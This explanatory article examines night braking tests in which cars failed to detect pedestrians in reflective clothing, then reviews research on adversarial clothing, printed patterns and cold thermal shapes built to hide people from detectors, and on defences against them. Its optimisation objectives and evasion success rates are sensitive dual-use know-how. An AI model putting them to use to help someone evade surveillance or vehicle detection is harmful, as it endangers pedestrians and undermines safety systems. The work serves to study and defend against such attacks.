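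AAA's sample is small too. Streetsblog USA mentions six runs per car, but 60 and 95 percent correspond to 12 and 19 runs out of 20, which would mean five per car. With only four cars, one that always fails lowers the overall rate by 25 percentage points. The test speed was also low. According to Streetsblog USA, more than 80 percent of US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 happened on roads with limits of at least 35 miles an hour (56 km/h).

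### A safety vest, work clothes and a schoolchild

The German motoring club ADAC published the newest of the three tests in October 2026. It tested a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The engineers first measured how each car reacted in the dark to an adult dummy and a child dummy without reflective clothing. They then tested the clothing in each scenario at the highest speed at which that car had avoided a collision.

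| Dummy | Result for the six cars |
| --- | --- |
| Adult in an ordinary safety vest | All avoided a collision |
| Adult in standard reflective work clothes | Nearly all failed to detect the dummy or reacted much too late |
| Child in dark clothing | All detected the dummy |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Nearly all failed |

Only the Mercedes detected the child in reflective clothing who came out from behind a parked car. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that in the test with the work clothes, the car warned too late or braked only partly and couldn't fully prevent the collision.

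ADAC's choice of speeds makes the test very sensitive. Suppose a car at 50 km/h can just stop in front of a dummy, braking at 9 metres per second squared. If it starts to brake a tenth of a second later, it travels another 1.4 metres first. It is then still moving at

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 9 \times 1.4} \approx 5 \text{ m/s}$$

when it reaches the dummy, or 18 km/h. A slight delay in detection can thus turn success into a serious collision. This can't explain the runs in which a car didn't react at all, but ADAC's announcement doesn't separate those from the late reactions, and it gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs. Because each car had its own reference speed, the results also can't rank the six models.

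Another weakness of the child test is that it combined the reflective clothing with a school bag, which considerably changes the outline of a small body. In Canadian track tests that Kidd and Spivey cite, four of five cars warned later when a child dummy wore a hat, a blue jacket and a backpack, but no special reflective clothing. ADAC's result is still alarming for parents, since schoolchildren carry bags, but engineers can't tell from it how much of the failure the reflectors caused.

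### A segmented form

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' systems may have registered the strips on black clothing as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". At night the camera would record separate bright bars at the ankles, knees and wrists, with little or nothing between them. A human driver can still recognise the walk, but a detector that needs a connected outline of torso and legs can't. The bars may also look like parts of another object.

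The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation but say the cause remains unclear. They could not see the images or scores inside the cars, so they inferred everything from whether the brakes came on.

The Mazda's results fit the idea well. A reflective jacket lights up the torso as one connected shape, and on the unlit road the Mazda braked harder for it than for black clothing. Narrow strips break up the body, and the Mazda did not respond to them. AAA's tests fit too. No car had trouble with the strips in daylight, when they stand out much less from the rest of the clothing.

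The Honda's results are harder to explain this way, since it ignored the jacket as well. Detectors miss people more often when their legs are hidden, and the bright jacket could have made the black trousers harder to see. But the Honda braked a little for the all-black outfit under street lighting, when the legs were just as dark.

ADAC's engineers suspect specifically that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems, a spokesman told dpa-AFX (*Stichprobe*, 2026). Work trousers, for example, have such strips but an ordinary vest does not, which would explain why all six cars coped with the vest. Marker posts, barriers and bicycles also have reflectors near the ground, so a detector trained on many night images could have learned to count low, bright spots as evidence against a pedestrian. Nobody has tested this, and it does not explain why the Honda did not react to a jacket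 with no reflective material below the hips.

A fairly simple experiment could help decide between these ideas by testing the same dummy without a bag at several speeds, with strips only above the waist, then only below it, and then everywhere.

### Is the camera dazzled?

Glare is the simplest alternative explanation, but the Mazda's clearly better results with the jacket than with the strips suggest it wasn't the main problem there. A reflective strip in the headlights can be hundreds of times brighter than the black cloth beside it, which might overload the camera around the strip. If glare were the main problem, the jacket should have been worse than the strips, because it returned light from a much larger area. Glare remains possible for the Honda, which failed with both the jacket and the strips.

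High beams helped both cars detect a dummy in black, but Kidd and Spivey didn't test them with reflective clothing. Those tests would have helped show whether glare was the problem, because brighter headlights should make glare worse. Another useful control would be strips of plain white cloth, which would divide the body in the same way but send much less light back to the camera.

Glare and the segmented form may also have the same cause. Many cameras shorten their exposure when part of the scene is very bright. This protects the reflective strips from overexposure but makes the dark clothing between them even darker, so the software receives an image of a body in pieces. In that case the sensor would be working normally, and combining a short and a long exposure might solve the problem.

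Two of the three cars in the IIHS study also had radar, so at least one of the two that failed must have had it. Headlights can't dazzle radar, so that car's radar presumably registered something in the road, but the system did not brake without a pedestrian in the camera image. ADAC also tested both cars with camera and radar and cars that rely on cameras alone, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*. The failures were too widespread to blame on one type of sensor.

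ADAC concludes that the problem apparently lies less in the hardware than in how the software classifies road users, and that software updates could often fix it. It cites the Mercedes as proof that detection is possible, but the Mercedes has different cameras as well as different software, so its success doesn't show that an update would be enough for the Dacia or the Opel. Stronger evidence for ADAC's conclusion is that all six cars detected the adult in a vest and the child in dark clothing. Their sensors evidently recorded usable images of both a reflective adult and a small child in the dark, which makes software a plausible cause of the failures. Only the manufacturers can confirm this, by checking whether the camera images from the failed runs show a recognisable person and what score the detector gave.

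### Cars that know the dummy too well

Another explanation, which Kidd and Spivey suspect, is that manufacturers fit their software too closely to the test dummy. The engineering society SAE International publishes a recommendation for such dummies, J3116, and test organisations around the world use dummies built to fixed requirements. These requirements are meant to make the dummy look like a person to cameras and other sensors, and to make results from different test tracks comparable.

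AAA's experience from more than a decade of testing supports this. Its director of automotive research, Greg Brannon, told Streetsblog USA that car makers have become better at passing the standards, but performance drops in conditions the standards don't cover. His view deserves some weight because he has seen many cars fail, though he describes a general pattern, not the software of any particular car.

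The clothing results only partly support the idea that carmakers tune their systems to the test dummy. In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a system tuned to them should do better with dark clothes than with white ones. The Mazda did at 20 lux, slowing by 84 percent for black clothing and 32 percent for white. The Honda did the opposite at 10 lux, slowing by 9 percent for black and 95 percent for white, so if its engineers tuned the system to the dummy, they didn't tune it to the dark clothing.

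Tuning to the dummy's outline is more plausible. The Canadian tests involved 13 cars and more than 1,000 runs, and the colour of the clothing made no significant difference overall. When an umbrella was added to an adult dummy already wearing a hat, a dark jacket and a bag, all five cars tested avoided fewer collisions than with the standard dummy. But an umbrella would probably make a pedestrian harder to recognise even if the engineers had never seen a test dummy, because it hides part of the body and appears in relatively few training images. The tests covered few cars and repetitions for each change, so they can't distinguish deliberate tuning from a lack of variety in the training data.

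A better test would compare the dummy with real people of similar size, wearing the same clothes and filmed from the same distance. If the detector consistently gave the dummy higher scores, that would be good evidence that it had been tuned to the dummy. Manufacturers could run this test on recorded video, without driving a car toward anyone.

The tuning explanation could be true alongside the others. Glare, exposure or a broken outline might cause the failure on a given night, and narrow testing would explain why nobody corrected it before the car went on sale.

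### What the official tests require

The American braking standard allows no contact with the mannequin, even in the dark. The Honda and Mazda would probably have failed it even with the dummy in black. With low beams on the unlit road, the Honda didn't slow at all and the Mazda lost only 30 percent of its speed. The standard should force a considerable improvement at night, but its main deadline is years away, and cars that detect one mannequin better in the dark won't necessarily detect a road worker better.

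The United States also has a consumer rating programme, which informs buyers but doesn't decide whether a car may be sold. It recently added pass/fail tests for driver assistance. According to The Brake Report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration postponed the full introduction of these tests from model year 2026 to 2027, after the car makers' association raised unresolved questions about the procedures.

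NHTSA reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* that a later version of the 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass. A Model Y was among the five cars that failed ADAC's test with the child in reflective clothing. The two cars may have had different software, but the results need not conflict, because regulators do not ask for the child test. AAA wants the rating programme to add more night scenarios and dummies in high-visibility clothing.

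Since July 2026, every newly registered car in Germany has needed emergency braking with pedestrian detection, dpa-AFX reports. The law doesn't require the system to work when pedestrians wear the reflective clothing that ADAC tested. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that awards safety stars to new cars, tests pedestrian braking at night and greatly expanded its range of scenarios in 2026. Its tests still don't vary the pedestrian's clothing, according to Auto.cz.

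More outfits would make testing slower and more expensive. With four outfits, three lighting levels and two directions, Kidd and Spivey already needed 24 conditions per car at a single speed, before the extra runs with high beams. A test organisation could limit the number of runs by publishing a long list of everyday outfits and drawing two or three at random. Manufacturers would then have to prepare for the whole list. But the organisation would have to use the same draw for every car in a comparison, or one model might get a worse rating because it drew harder clothes.

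### Whether to keep wearing it

ADAC advises pedestrians, particularly children, to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark months. It judges that the safety gain far outweighs the added risk of a braking system reacting late or not at all. It gives no calculation, but figures for human drivers support the advice. According to a road-safety notice on Presseportal, a German press-release service, drivers in poor light can see a darkly dressed child from about 25 metres and a child in a reflective vest from up to 140 metres.

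At 50 km/h, a driver who needs one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road stops in about 25 metres. Dark clothing leaves no margin, while 140 metres gives the driver about ten seconds. Automatic braking matters only if the driver still doesn't react. Crash data so far show almost no benefit from these systems on dark roads, so a pedestrian there loses little protection by wearing clothing that a car may fail to recognise. This could change as automatic braking improves at night and drivers come to rely on it.

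For adults who can choose, ADAC's results favour an ordinary vest, the only reflective outfit in its test that all six cars handled. Road workers, paramedics and breakdown crews often can't choose because their employers require the full outfit, and they may have to stand in a traffic lane at night. Brannon told Streetsblog USA that the US roadside assistance industry loses a worker every other week on average. It is unclear how many of those deaths involved a car with automatic braking, or whether clothing played any part.

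## Patterns and shapes designed to hide a person

The reflective clothes in the night braking tests interfered with the cars' pedestrian detection by accident. Since 2019, researchers have also computed adversarial patterns meant to hide the wearer, mostly to find out how vulnerable detectors are. Some of these patterns work when people wear them in front of a camera, but their success rate can drop from above 80 or 90 percent to below 20 percent when the distance or the detector's confidence threshold changes.

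### What the program minimises

The optimisation starts with photographs or computer-generated images of people. A program adds a trial pattern to each person, runs the detector and records the scores. With access to the detector's weights, it can also calculate how a small change anywhere in the pattern would affect those scores. It then changes the pattern in the direction that lowers them, and repeats this until they stop falling. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, state the goal in a form that comes down to

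$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,\bar{s}(x \oplus p)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an image of a person, $x \oplus p$ is the same image with pattern $p$ added, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean score of all boxes the detector labels as a person. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many images with different people, backgrounds, viewing angles and brightness.

The program has to average because a printed pattern can't change once someone is wearing it. Suppose it compares two patterns in three situations:

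| Situation | Score with pattern A | Score with pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facing the camera in sunlight | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Turned to the side | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| In the shade | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the program used only the first image, it would choose pattern A, which fails as soon as the person turns. Pattern B has the lower average score, and at a threshold of 0.5 it hides the person in all three situations. At a threshold of 0.25, however, A still hides the person in one situation and B in none. The pattern with the lowest average score therefore does not always hide the person most often.

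### From a held board to whole outfits

The first well-known design, in 2019, was a printed board that a person held in front of the body. In 2020 another group put a pattern on a T-shirt and allowed for creases in the cloth when optimising the pattern. Textures introduced in 2022 covered whole garments, so that a camera to the side or behind would also capture part of the pattern.

*AdvReal* (2025) retested these designs on clothing alongside its own. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a YOLOv5 detector missed the wearer in good light, at a threshold of 0.5. Each figure is based on about 37 pictures.

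| Design | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held board, 2019 | 81 | 35 | 27 |
| T-shirt, 2020 | 81 | 73 | 8 |
| All-over texture, 2022 | 97 | 82 | 21 |
| T-SEA, 2023 | 84 | 94 | 81 |
| *AdvReal*, made for YOLOv5 | 84 | 95 | 97 |

The comparison favours the last row because the older designs targeted a different detector. But a version of the *AdvReal* pattern made for YOLOv2 did almost as well in good light. In poor light it worked in only 34 percent of pictures at 4 metres. *AdvReal* does not report the number of wearers or the miss rate for ordinary clothes at these distances. A car at 55 km/h covers 4 metres in about a quarter of a second, so detecting a pedestrian at that distance would be far too late for braking.

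In the 2024 conference paper *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues explain why older patterns become less effective with distance. Most programs that design these patterns simulate a distant person by only shrinking the pattern. In reality, air scatters light and shifts colours towards that of the sky, the camera blurs neighbouring points together, and its software then sharpens the result. The programs therefore optimise the pattern for images that a real camera would not record.

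Fine detail also disappears. With the camera from the earlier braking example, a button two centimetres wide covers two pixels at 10 metres and half a pixel at 40. From far away, only large areas of light and dark remain, and those that work best at 40 metres may be wrong for 4 metres. Cheng and colleagues minimise a sum over several distances $d$ and images $i$:

$$L = \sum_{d}\sum_{i}\left(\lambda_c\,\bar{c}_{d,i} + \lambda_u\,\bar{u}_{d,i}\right)$$

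Here $\bar{c}$ is the mean score of the correct boxes, $\bar{u}$ is their mean overlap with the person, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. Cheng and colleagues tested their designs on five volunteers. None of their detectors reliably found pedestrians beyond about 41 metres, so a missed detection at longer distances would not show that an attack had worked.

### Staying hidden for a whole walk

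Against video, a pattern has to keep working from frame to frame. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore optimised an outfit over entire simulated walks, including the movement of the cloth. Their objective gives more weight to the frames in which the person is easiest to detect:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t L_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}}$$

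$L_t$ is the person score in frame $t$. For a walk of only two frames, with scores of 0.1 and 0.8 and $\gamma = 2$, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8. The program would then concentrate on the second frame, where the outfit is failing.

Zhou and colleagues optimised the outfit against YOLOv3 and tested it at a threshold of 0.3. In the simulation, the camera was 4 metres from the person and pointed steeply down at them.

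| Test | Average share of frames hidden | Clips with the person hidden throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, 2,160 clips | 94.7% | 73.6% |
| Real video, 200 clips | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Real video, outfit made without the sequence objective | 71.3% | 4.2% |

The last column shows the benefit of the sequence objective most clearly. It also confirms that misses come in runs, since only about one 60-frame stretch in 7,000 would pass without a detection if misses were independent. Even so, the detector found the person at least once in six out of ten real clips. That would be enough to trigger an alarm that responds to a single detection, but perhaps not to start a track that requires several in a row.

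Part of the effect in the simulation may come from the steep camera angle. Zhou and colleagues compared their outfit with four older designs, but not with ordinary clothes. Every older design did much better when the camera looked down at 70 degrees than at 40. The weakest went from 7 to 53 percent, which is hard to explain by the pattern alone. The detector is probably worse at detecting people from above, whatever they wear.

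### A surveillance camera five metres up

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested clothing designed to hide people from high-mounted cameras, with ordinary clothes as a control. Their objective also covers sequences of frames, and it penalises a new detection more the longer the person has been hidden. They filmed with a commercial surveillance camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. In the distance test, people were between 5 and 30 metres away.

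The clothing worked in 392 of 525 real images (74.7 percent, though Huang and colleagues report 74.8) against YOLOv5n, the smallest version of YOLOv5, at a threshold of 0.5. The mean confidence score for a person fell from 84.30 to 39.38 percent. Because these figures are based on images rather than people, the result is less certain than one from 525 independent tests.

They also recorded ten videos in which wearers moved in different ways. The table shows how often, in percent, the detector still found them. When they wore ordinary clothes, it found them every time.

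| Movement | All-over texture, 2022 | *AdvReal* | *AdvSerial* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Running | 49 | 42 | 16 |
| Swinging the arms | 61 | 52 | 29 |
| Walking | 53 | 57 | 36 |

The newest design hid people standing still no better than the one from 2022. It improved only at hiding people who were moving, and people walking remained the hardest to hide. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the unaltered body to the detector. This fits the finding that detectors more easily find people with bent or spread limbs, but it doesn't explain why the detector found running people less than half as often as walking people.

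In simulated views from above, success was close to 100 percent at downward angles of up to 60 degrees, but dropped to 57 percent when the camera was almost overhead, because the head and shoulders then hid the torso. In other simulations, which varied the weather, a version of the pattern worked in 35 percent of sunny images and 67 percent of night images. Much of that difference arose because the detector was worse at finding people at night, when it missed 31 percent of those in ordinary clothes, compared with 6 percent in sunshine. The pattern itself added about 36 percentage points at night and 29 in the sun.

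### In thermal images, only the shape is left

A printed pattern mostly disappears in a thermal image, but a person can still alter the image by covering part of the body with something that looks cold to the camera. The covered area has almost the same brightness throughout, so the person can adjust only its outline.

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, searched for the outline that hides a person best. Some earlier programs had built shapes from a grid of pixels, which tended to break up into fragments. Others had joined a few points with smooth curves, but could improve them only by trial and error. Yong and colleagues describe the outline as a sum of waves, so their program can calculate how each small change in the curve affects the detector.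 The main part of their objective is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_i \log(1 - s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of candidate box $i$ on the person. A score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, a score of 0.45 adds 0.6 and a score of 0.1 adds only 0.1, so the program works hardest on the strongest candidates. It has to include every candidate before duplicate removal. If it suppressed only the best box, the second-best would take its place. Further terms keep the shape small and its edge smooth.

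In the main outdoor test, one person with the shape walked towards the camera, from 45 metres away to 15 metres away. The table shows the percentage of cases in which YOLOv3 missed this person.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 to 45 m | 10 | 92 | 100 |
| 25 to 35 m | 11 | 60 | 88 |
| 15 to 25 m | 4 | 16 | 31 |

Yong and colleagues summarise this as over 88 percent success beyond 25 metres. That is correct at a threshold of 0.5, but success falls to about 10 percent at a threshold of 0.1. It also falls to 31 percent when the person is closer than 25 metres, which they attribute to the detector having more detail. There was no matching walk without the shape, but in other scenes the detector consistently found a second person who stood beside the first and had no shape. Poor detection of distant people is therefore unlikely to explain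 most of the result.

If a pattern or shape hid a person from a car's camera until they were 25 metres away, the danger would be serious, but the car could sometimes still stop in time. From 55 km/h on a dry road, a car can stop in about 13 metres once its brakes are fully on. That would leave about 0.8 seconds to detect the person, estimate their movement and decide what to do. For a fixed surveillance camera, the only effect would be that it detected the person later.

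In other tests at 20 metres, with a threshold of 0.5, success ranged from 44 percent with a moving camera to 100 percent with the shape on the person's back. The moving-camera result is the most relevant to cars. With a moving person, success was 74 percent, more than double the 31 percent in the closest part of the long walk. One walk by one person is too little evidence for a precise success rate.

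A flat, cold shape has no surface texture, so the attack can't depend on a detector's bias toward texture over shape. Adding edges inside the body and hiding part of it is evidently enough to fool the detector. Yong and colleagues also optimised a plain white shape for ordinary images and report that it worked there too.

### One person scored 0.45

Suppose a detector gives someone a score of 0.92 in ordinary clothes and 0.45 with an adversarial shape. As with the shirt in the first section, whether the attack has worked depends on the threshold:

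| Confidence threshold | Does the system keep the box? | Result of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | No | Success |
| 0.5 | No | Success |
| 0.4 | Yes | Failure |
| 0.25 | Yes | Failure |

Yong and colleagues criticise earlier thermal studies for reporting success at a high threshold such as 0.7. They say success could fall from over 90 percent to under 20 percent when the threshold dropped to 0.4. If 92 of 100 test images score below 0.7 but only 18 score below 0.4, the shape has made the detector less sure of the person in the 74 images in between, but a system with a threshold of 0.4 would still find them. In their own simulated test of one older method, success fell from about 95 percent at a threshold of 0.8 to 10 percent at 0.6.

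The criticism is fair, and it also applies to their own shape, which fails at a lower threshold, and to *AdvSerial*. If the 133 images in which the detector still found the wearer had an average score between 0.65 and 0.8, the other 392 must have averaged between about 0.26 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would then probably find the wearer in many of those images too.

The number of extra false alarms from a lower threshold depends on how the attack changes the ranking of the boxes by score, which average precision measures. If a pattern lowered every score by the same proportion, the ranking and the average precision would stay the same. In Yong and colleagues' digital tests, the shape lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 1.0 to 0.91. Most correct boxes evidently still outranked the false ones, so an operator could recover them with few extra false alarms. Average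 precision dropped to 0.21 for Faster R-CNN and to 0.30 for RetinaNet, another open detector, so a lower threshold would add many false boxes while recovering the person. In the event-camera test described earlier, it dropped to zero.

These digital tests used about 120 images that were particularly easy for the detector, each with an average precision of 1.0 before the attack. On an ordinary street, some false boxes would score about as high as correct ones even without an attack, so lowering the threshold would probably add more false detections there, even for YOLOv3.

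### Why a pattern fails on another detector

Two detectors can give the same person the same score for different reasons. Suppose both start with $z = 1.5$, which gives a score of 0.82, and the program can make one of two changes to a garment. The first change lowers $z$ by 2.7 in detector A but only by 0.4 in detector B. The second lowers it by 0.6 in A and 2.5 in B. If the program has access only to A, it chooses the first change, which lowers A's score to 0.23 but B's only to 0.75.

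The program could instead optimise the pattern against both detectors. If it could make half of each change, the scores would be 0.46 for A and 0.51 for B. This pattern has some effect on both, but it is much weaker against A than the specialised one, and B still detects the person at a threshold of 0.5.

*AdvReal* measured this loss in simulation with a pattern made for YOLOv2. The pattern worked in 89 percent of images on YOLOv2, in 67 to 78 percent on five newer YOLO detectors, in 59 percent on a DETR-type detector and in 51 percent on the two-stage Faster R-CNN. *AdvReal* suggests that the separate proposal stage in Faster R-CNN filters out some of the misleading evidence, and that DETR-type detectors dilute it by combining information from the whole image. This is plausible, but the detectors also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The 2019 board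 design even worked better on YOLOv5 (52 percent) than on YOLOv2 (34 percent), the detector it was made for.

The abstract of *AdvReal* presents a 70 percent success rate on YOLOv12, a 2025 detector, as a real-world result, but the body of the paper attributes the figure to simulated tests. This matters a lot because *AdvSerial* later tested the *AdvReal* pattern in another simulation. The two studies come from largely the same research group and use the same thresholds. The table shows the percentage of people the detector missed in each study.

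| Pattern | Detector | *AdvReal* simulation | *AdvSerial* simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain white | YOLOv2 | 1 | 17 |
| Board design, 2019 | YOLOv2 | 34 | 53 |
| Natural-looking print, 2021 | YOLOv2 | 6 | 69 |
| All-over texture, 2022 | YOLOv2 | 56 | 40 |
| *AdvReal* | YOLOv2 | 89 | 54 |
| *AdvReal* | YOLOv12 | 70 | 7 |

Even the ranking of the designs differed between the two studies. *AdvReal* placed its simulated people 1 to 4 metres from the camera, whereas *AdvSerial* used scenes from roadside cameras, so the views were very different. In each study, the group's newest pattern did best in a simulation that resembled the one used to make it. A simulated success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of pattern, detector and simulation, and can't be used to predict how well the pattern will work on another camera.

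*AdvSerial* did not transfer well to the newest detector either. A version made for YOLOv2 caused miss rates of 36 percent on YOLOv8, 33 percent on YOLOv10 and only 8 percent on YOLOv12. The results for Faster R-CNN are contradictory. In one comparison, a pattern supposedly made for YOLOv2 succeeds in 79 percent of cases, but elsewhere Huang and colleagues report success rates of 4 to 30 percent for patterns made for YOLO detectors. Perhaps the higher figure is for a pattern made for Faster R-CNN.

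Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that transfer can work with real clothes. At a threshold of 0.3, their outfit, made for YOLOv3, hid people from YOLOv8 in 84 percent of frames, from YOLOX in 81 percent, from SSD in 70 percent and from a DETR-type detector in 63 percent. There are no figures for ordinary clothes, so some of these misses may again be due to the camera angle.

Yan and colleagues designed their patterns to work on detectors other than the one they were made to fool. They optimised the patterns to lower detection scores, shift the boxes away from the person, and make duplicate removal delete more of the boxes. They tried every pairing of eight detectors on digitally altered photographs, and average precision always fell below 45 percent, measured against the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs. The paper's labels and text disagree about which detector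 was the target in each pairing, so it is unclear which detectors resist best. Volunteers wore the pattern only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to passers-by, and Yan and colleagues don't say how many volunteers there were.

### From open detectors to products on sale

These studies attacked open research detectors, which anyone can download and examine. Huang and colleagues used a commercial camera, but ran open detectors on its images instead of the manufacturer's software. Their result shows that a printed pattern can still work when captured through a real lens and sensor, but provides little evidence about whether the manufacturer's software would miss the wearer.

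The transfer tests are also easier than an attack on an unknown product. In *AdvReal* and *AdvSerial*, the attacked detectors used different networks but were all trained on the same public photo collection, Microsoft's COCO. A manufacturer may have trained its detector on millions of private images from its own cameras. It may also use a different threshold, combine several frames or, in a car, add radar.

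The test closest to a modern driving system used Sparse4D-v3, an open detector that combines images from several cameras with earlier frames. On recorded driving scenes, it missed 36 percent of people without an attack and 66 percent with the *AdvSerial* pattern. Huang and colleagues contrast this with older designs, most of which had little effect, but the T-shirt pattern from 2020 raised the miss rate to 65 percent. Combining cameras and frames evidently doesn't guarantee protection, even against an older pattern.

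An attacker who can't see the software's weights can still buy the same camera, try one design after another and keep the one that works. If the manufacturer built its product on an open detector, the attacker may not need many attempts. The night braking tests don't show whether a computed pattern would defeat finished products, because reflective strips affect the image differently and the cars' detectors may share few weaknesses with YOLOv3.

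The published evidence therefore justifies testing products against such clothing, but it does not justify quoting 75 or 88 percent as their failure rate. A manufacturer could run the test without revealing its software by having several people walk past the installed camera in a published adversarial outfit, in an equally bold ordinary print and in plain clothes, at the distances and detection threshold used in normal operation. It would then report how many people the system never detected and the share of frames in which it missed a person.

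## Defences and what they withstand

A manufacturer whose detector misses people in adversarial clothing can clean up the image before detection, train the detector differently, or use information from other frames and sensors. Many of these defences work well against patterns designed without knowledge of them, but they usually do much worse against adaptive attacks, in which the pattern is designed to get past the defence.

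### Cleaning up the image

Many defences look for suspicious regions and remove them before the detector runs. Jedi, for example, measures how varied the pixels in a small window are. If a share $p_i$ of the pixels has brightness $i$, the entropy of the window is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Computed patterns tend to be varied, so Jedi masks regions with high entropy and fills them in to match their surroundings. A window with a single brightness has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 equally common levels has an entropy of 4. Gravel and leaves also have high entropy, so Jedi can remove harmless parts of a scene too. SAC and NAPGuard use a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial patches.

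Filters suppress unusual values instead of cutting out a region. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) weakens the parts of an image where brightness changes sharply. Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the detector. Small adversarial patches often produce abnormally strong signals there, so FNC caps the signal strength at each position in the feature maps.

Defences that filter the image before detection need no new detector, but the filter may also remove useful evidence. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen defences against adaptive attacks. Against a printed board, local gradients smoothing (LGS), which suppresses steep gradients in the image, lowered the detector's average precision from 37 to 24 percent. This may be partly because a person's contour can have gradients as steep as those of a printed pattern.

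### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training images and keeps the correct labels. The program searches for the change $\delta$ that causes the largest error $L$, then adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\delta} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $x$ an image and $y$ its labels. The search must have a limit, or the program could paint over the person. Researchers originally limited the change to faint noise, at most about 4 of 256 brightness levels per pixel. Nobody can wear such noise, and *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found that training against it gave image classifiers only limited protection from stickers and printed spectacle frames.

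Training on small, strong patches is closer to the real threat, but it doesn't protect against patterns that cover whole garments. In Li and colleagues' tests, a detector trained this way reached an average precision of 35 percent against the printed board and under 2 percent against two all-over clothing textures. Enlarging the training patches beyond a certain size made the detector less robust, perhaps because they left too little of the object visible for the detector to learn from.

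PBCAT, Li and colleagues' method, combines small patches with faint noise across the whole image. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the detector's error most. With all these steps, average precision rose to 78 percent against the board and to 60 and 56 percent against the two textures. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, at 95.4 percent compared with 96.2.

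Training takes more computation than usual if the program searches for a new attack on every image. Ten search steps would take about eleven passes through the network instead of one. PBCAT reuses the calculations from ordinary training for the search, which keeps the amount of computation close to normal. After training, the detector runs as fast as before, which is an advantage over masking.

However, the benefit depends on the detector. A DETR-type detector trained with PBCAT reached 57 percent against one clothing texture but only 17 percent against the other.

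### One outfit against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such defences against clothes worn by real people. They optimised a shirt and trousers against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one without a defence, one protected by FNC and one trained on faint noise. Two actors turned in front of a camera four metres away. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew no box with a score above 0.5 that overlapped the person by more than 0.5.

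The table shows the success rate in percent, both for this outfit and for one optimised only against the undefended detector.

| Defence | Method | Outfit made for the undefended detector | Outfit made for three versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint noise | 5 | 65 |
| IDBD | Masks regions with high entropy and steep gradients | 25 | 70 |
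| UDF | Adds a trained border around the image | 73 | 81 |
| LGS | Weakens steep gradients | 28 | 83 |
| Jedi | Masks and fills in high-entropy regions | 79 | 88 |
| APE | Caps unusual signals in suspicious regions | 92 | 95 |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 96 | 96 |
| NAPGuard | Finds and removes patches | 96 | 96 |
| FNC | Caps strong signals everywhere | 95 | 98 |

The outfit defeated all nine defences in most images, although its designers had optimised it against only two of them. Adversarial training raised the share of images in which the detector found the wearer from 4 percent to 35 percent.

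The adversarially trained detector also gives the clearest evidence of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. The outfit made for the undefended detector almost never fooled it, but an outfit made specifically for it did so in 77 percent of images. Testing only the first outfit would have made adversarial training look like a solution.

With SAC and NAPGuard, the success rates for these two outfits and two others were exactly the same as with the undefended detector. The defences apparently found nothing to remove. This would make sense if their networks had learned to detect a compact patch with a visible border, since an all-over print has no such border.

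The percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 images, and with only two actors, differences of a few points between defences mean little. Zhang and colleagues don't report a physical test with ordinary clothes. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) included such a control in earlier clothing tests on the same type of detector. Clothes with a random camouflage print never hid the wearer, while the optimised print did so in 86 percent of images. An unusual print alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

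Attack success rates from the front exceeded 80 percent against every defence. Most were lower from the side, where less of the pattern shows. Averaged over all viewing angles, the rates stayed above 20 percent at every distance tested.

### Why clothes are harder than a patch

Masking works on a small patch because most of the person remains visible. In the earlier example of how regions contribute to a score, the person had $z = 1.5$, with 0.8 coming from the torso and 1.6 from the legs. If a program masks a patch covering the torso, $z$ falls to 0.7 and the score to 0.67. If it correctly masks an adversarial outfit covering both torso and legs, neither region contributes, so $z$ falls to −0.9 and the score to 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the person because of the masking itself.

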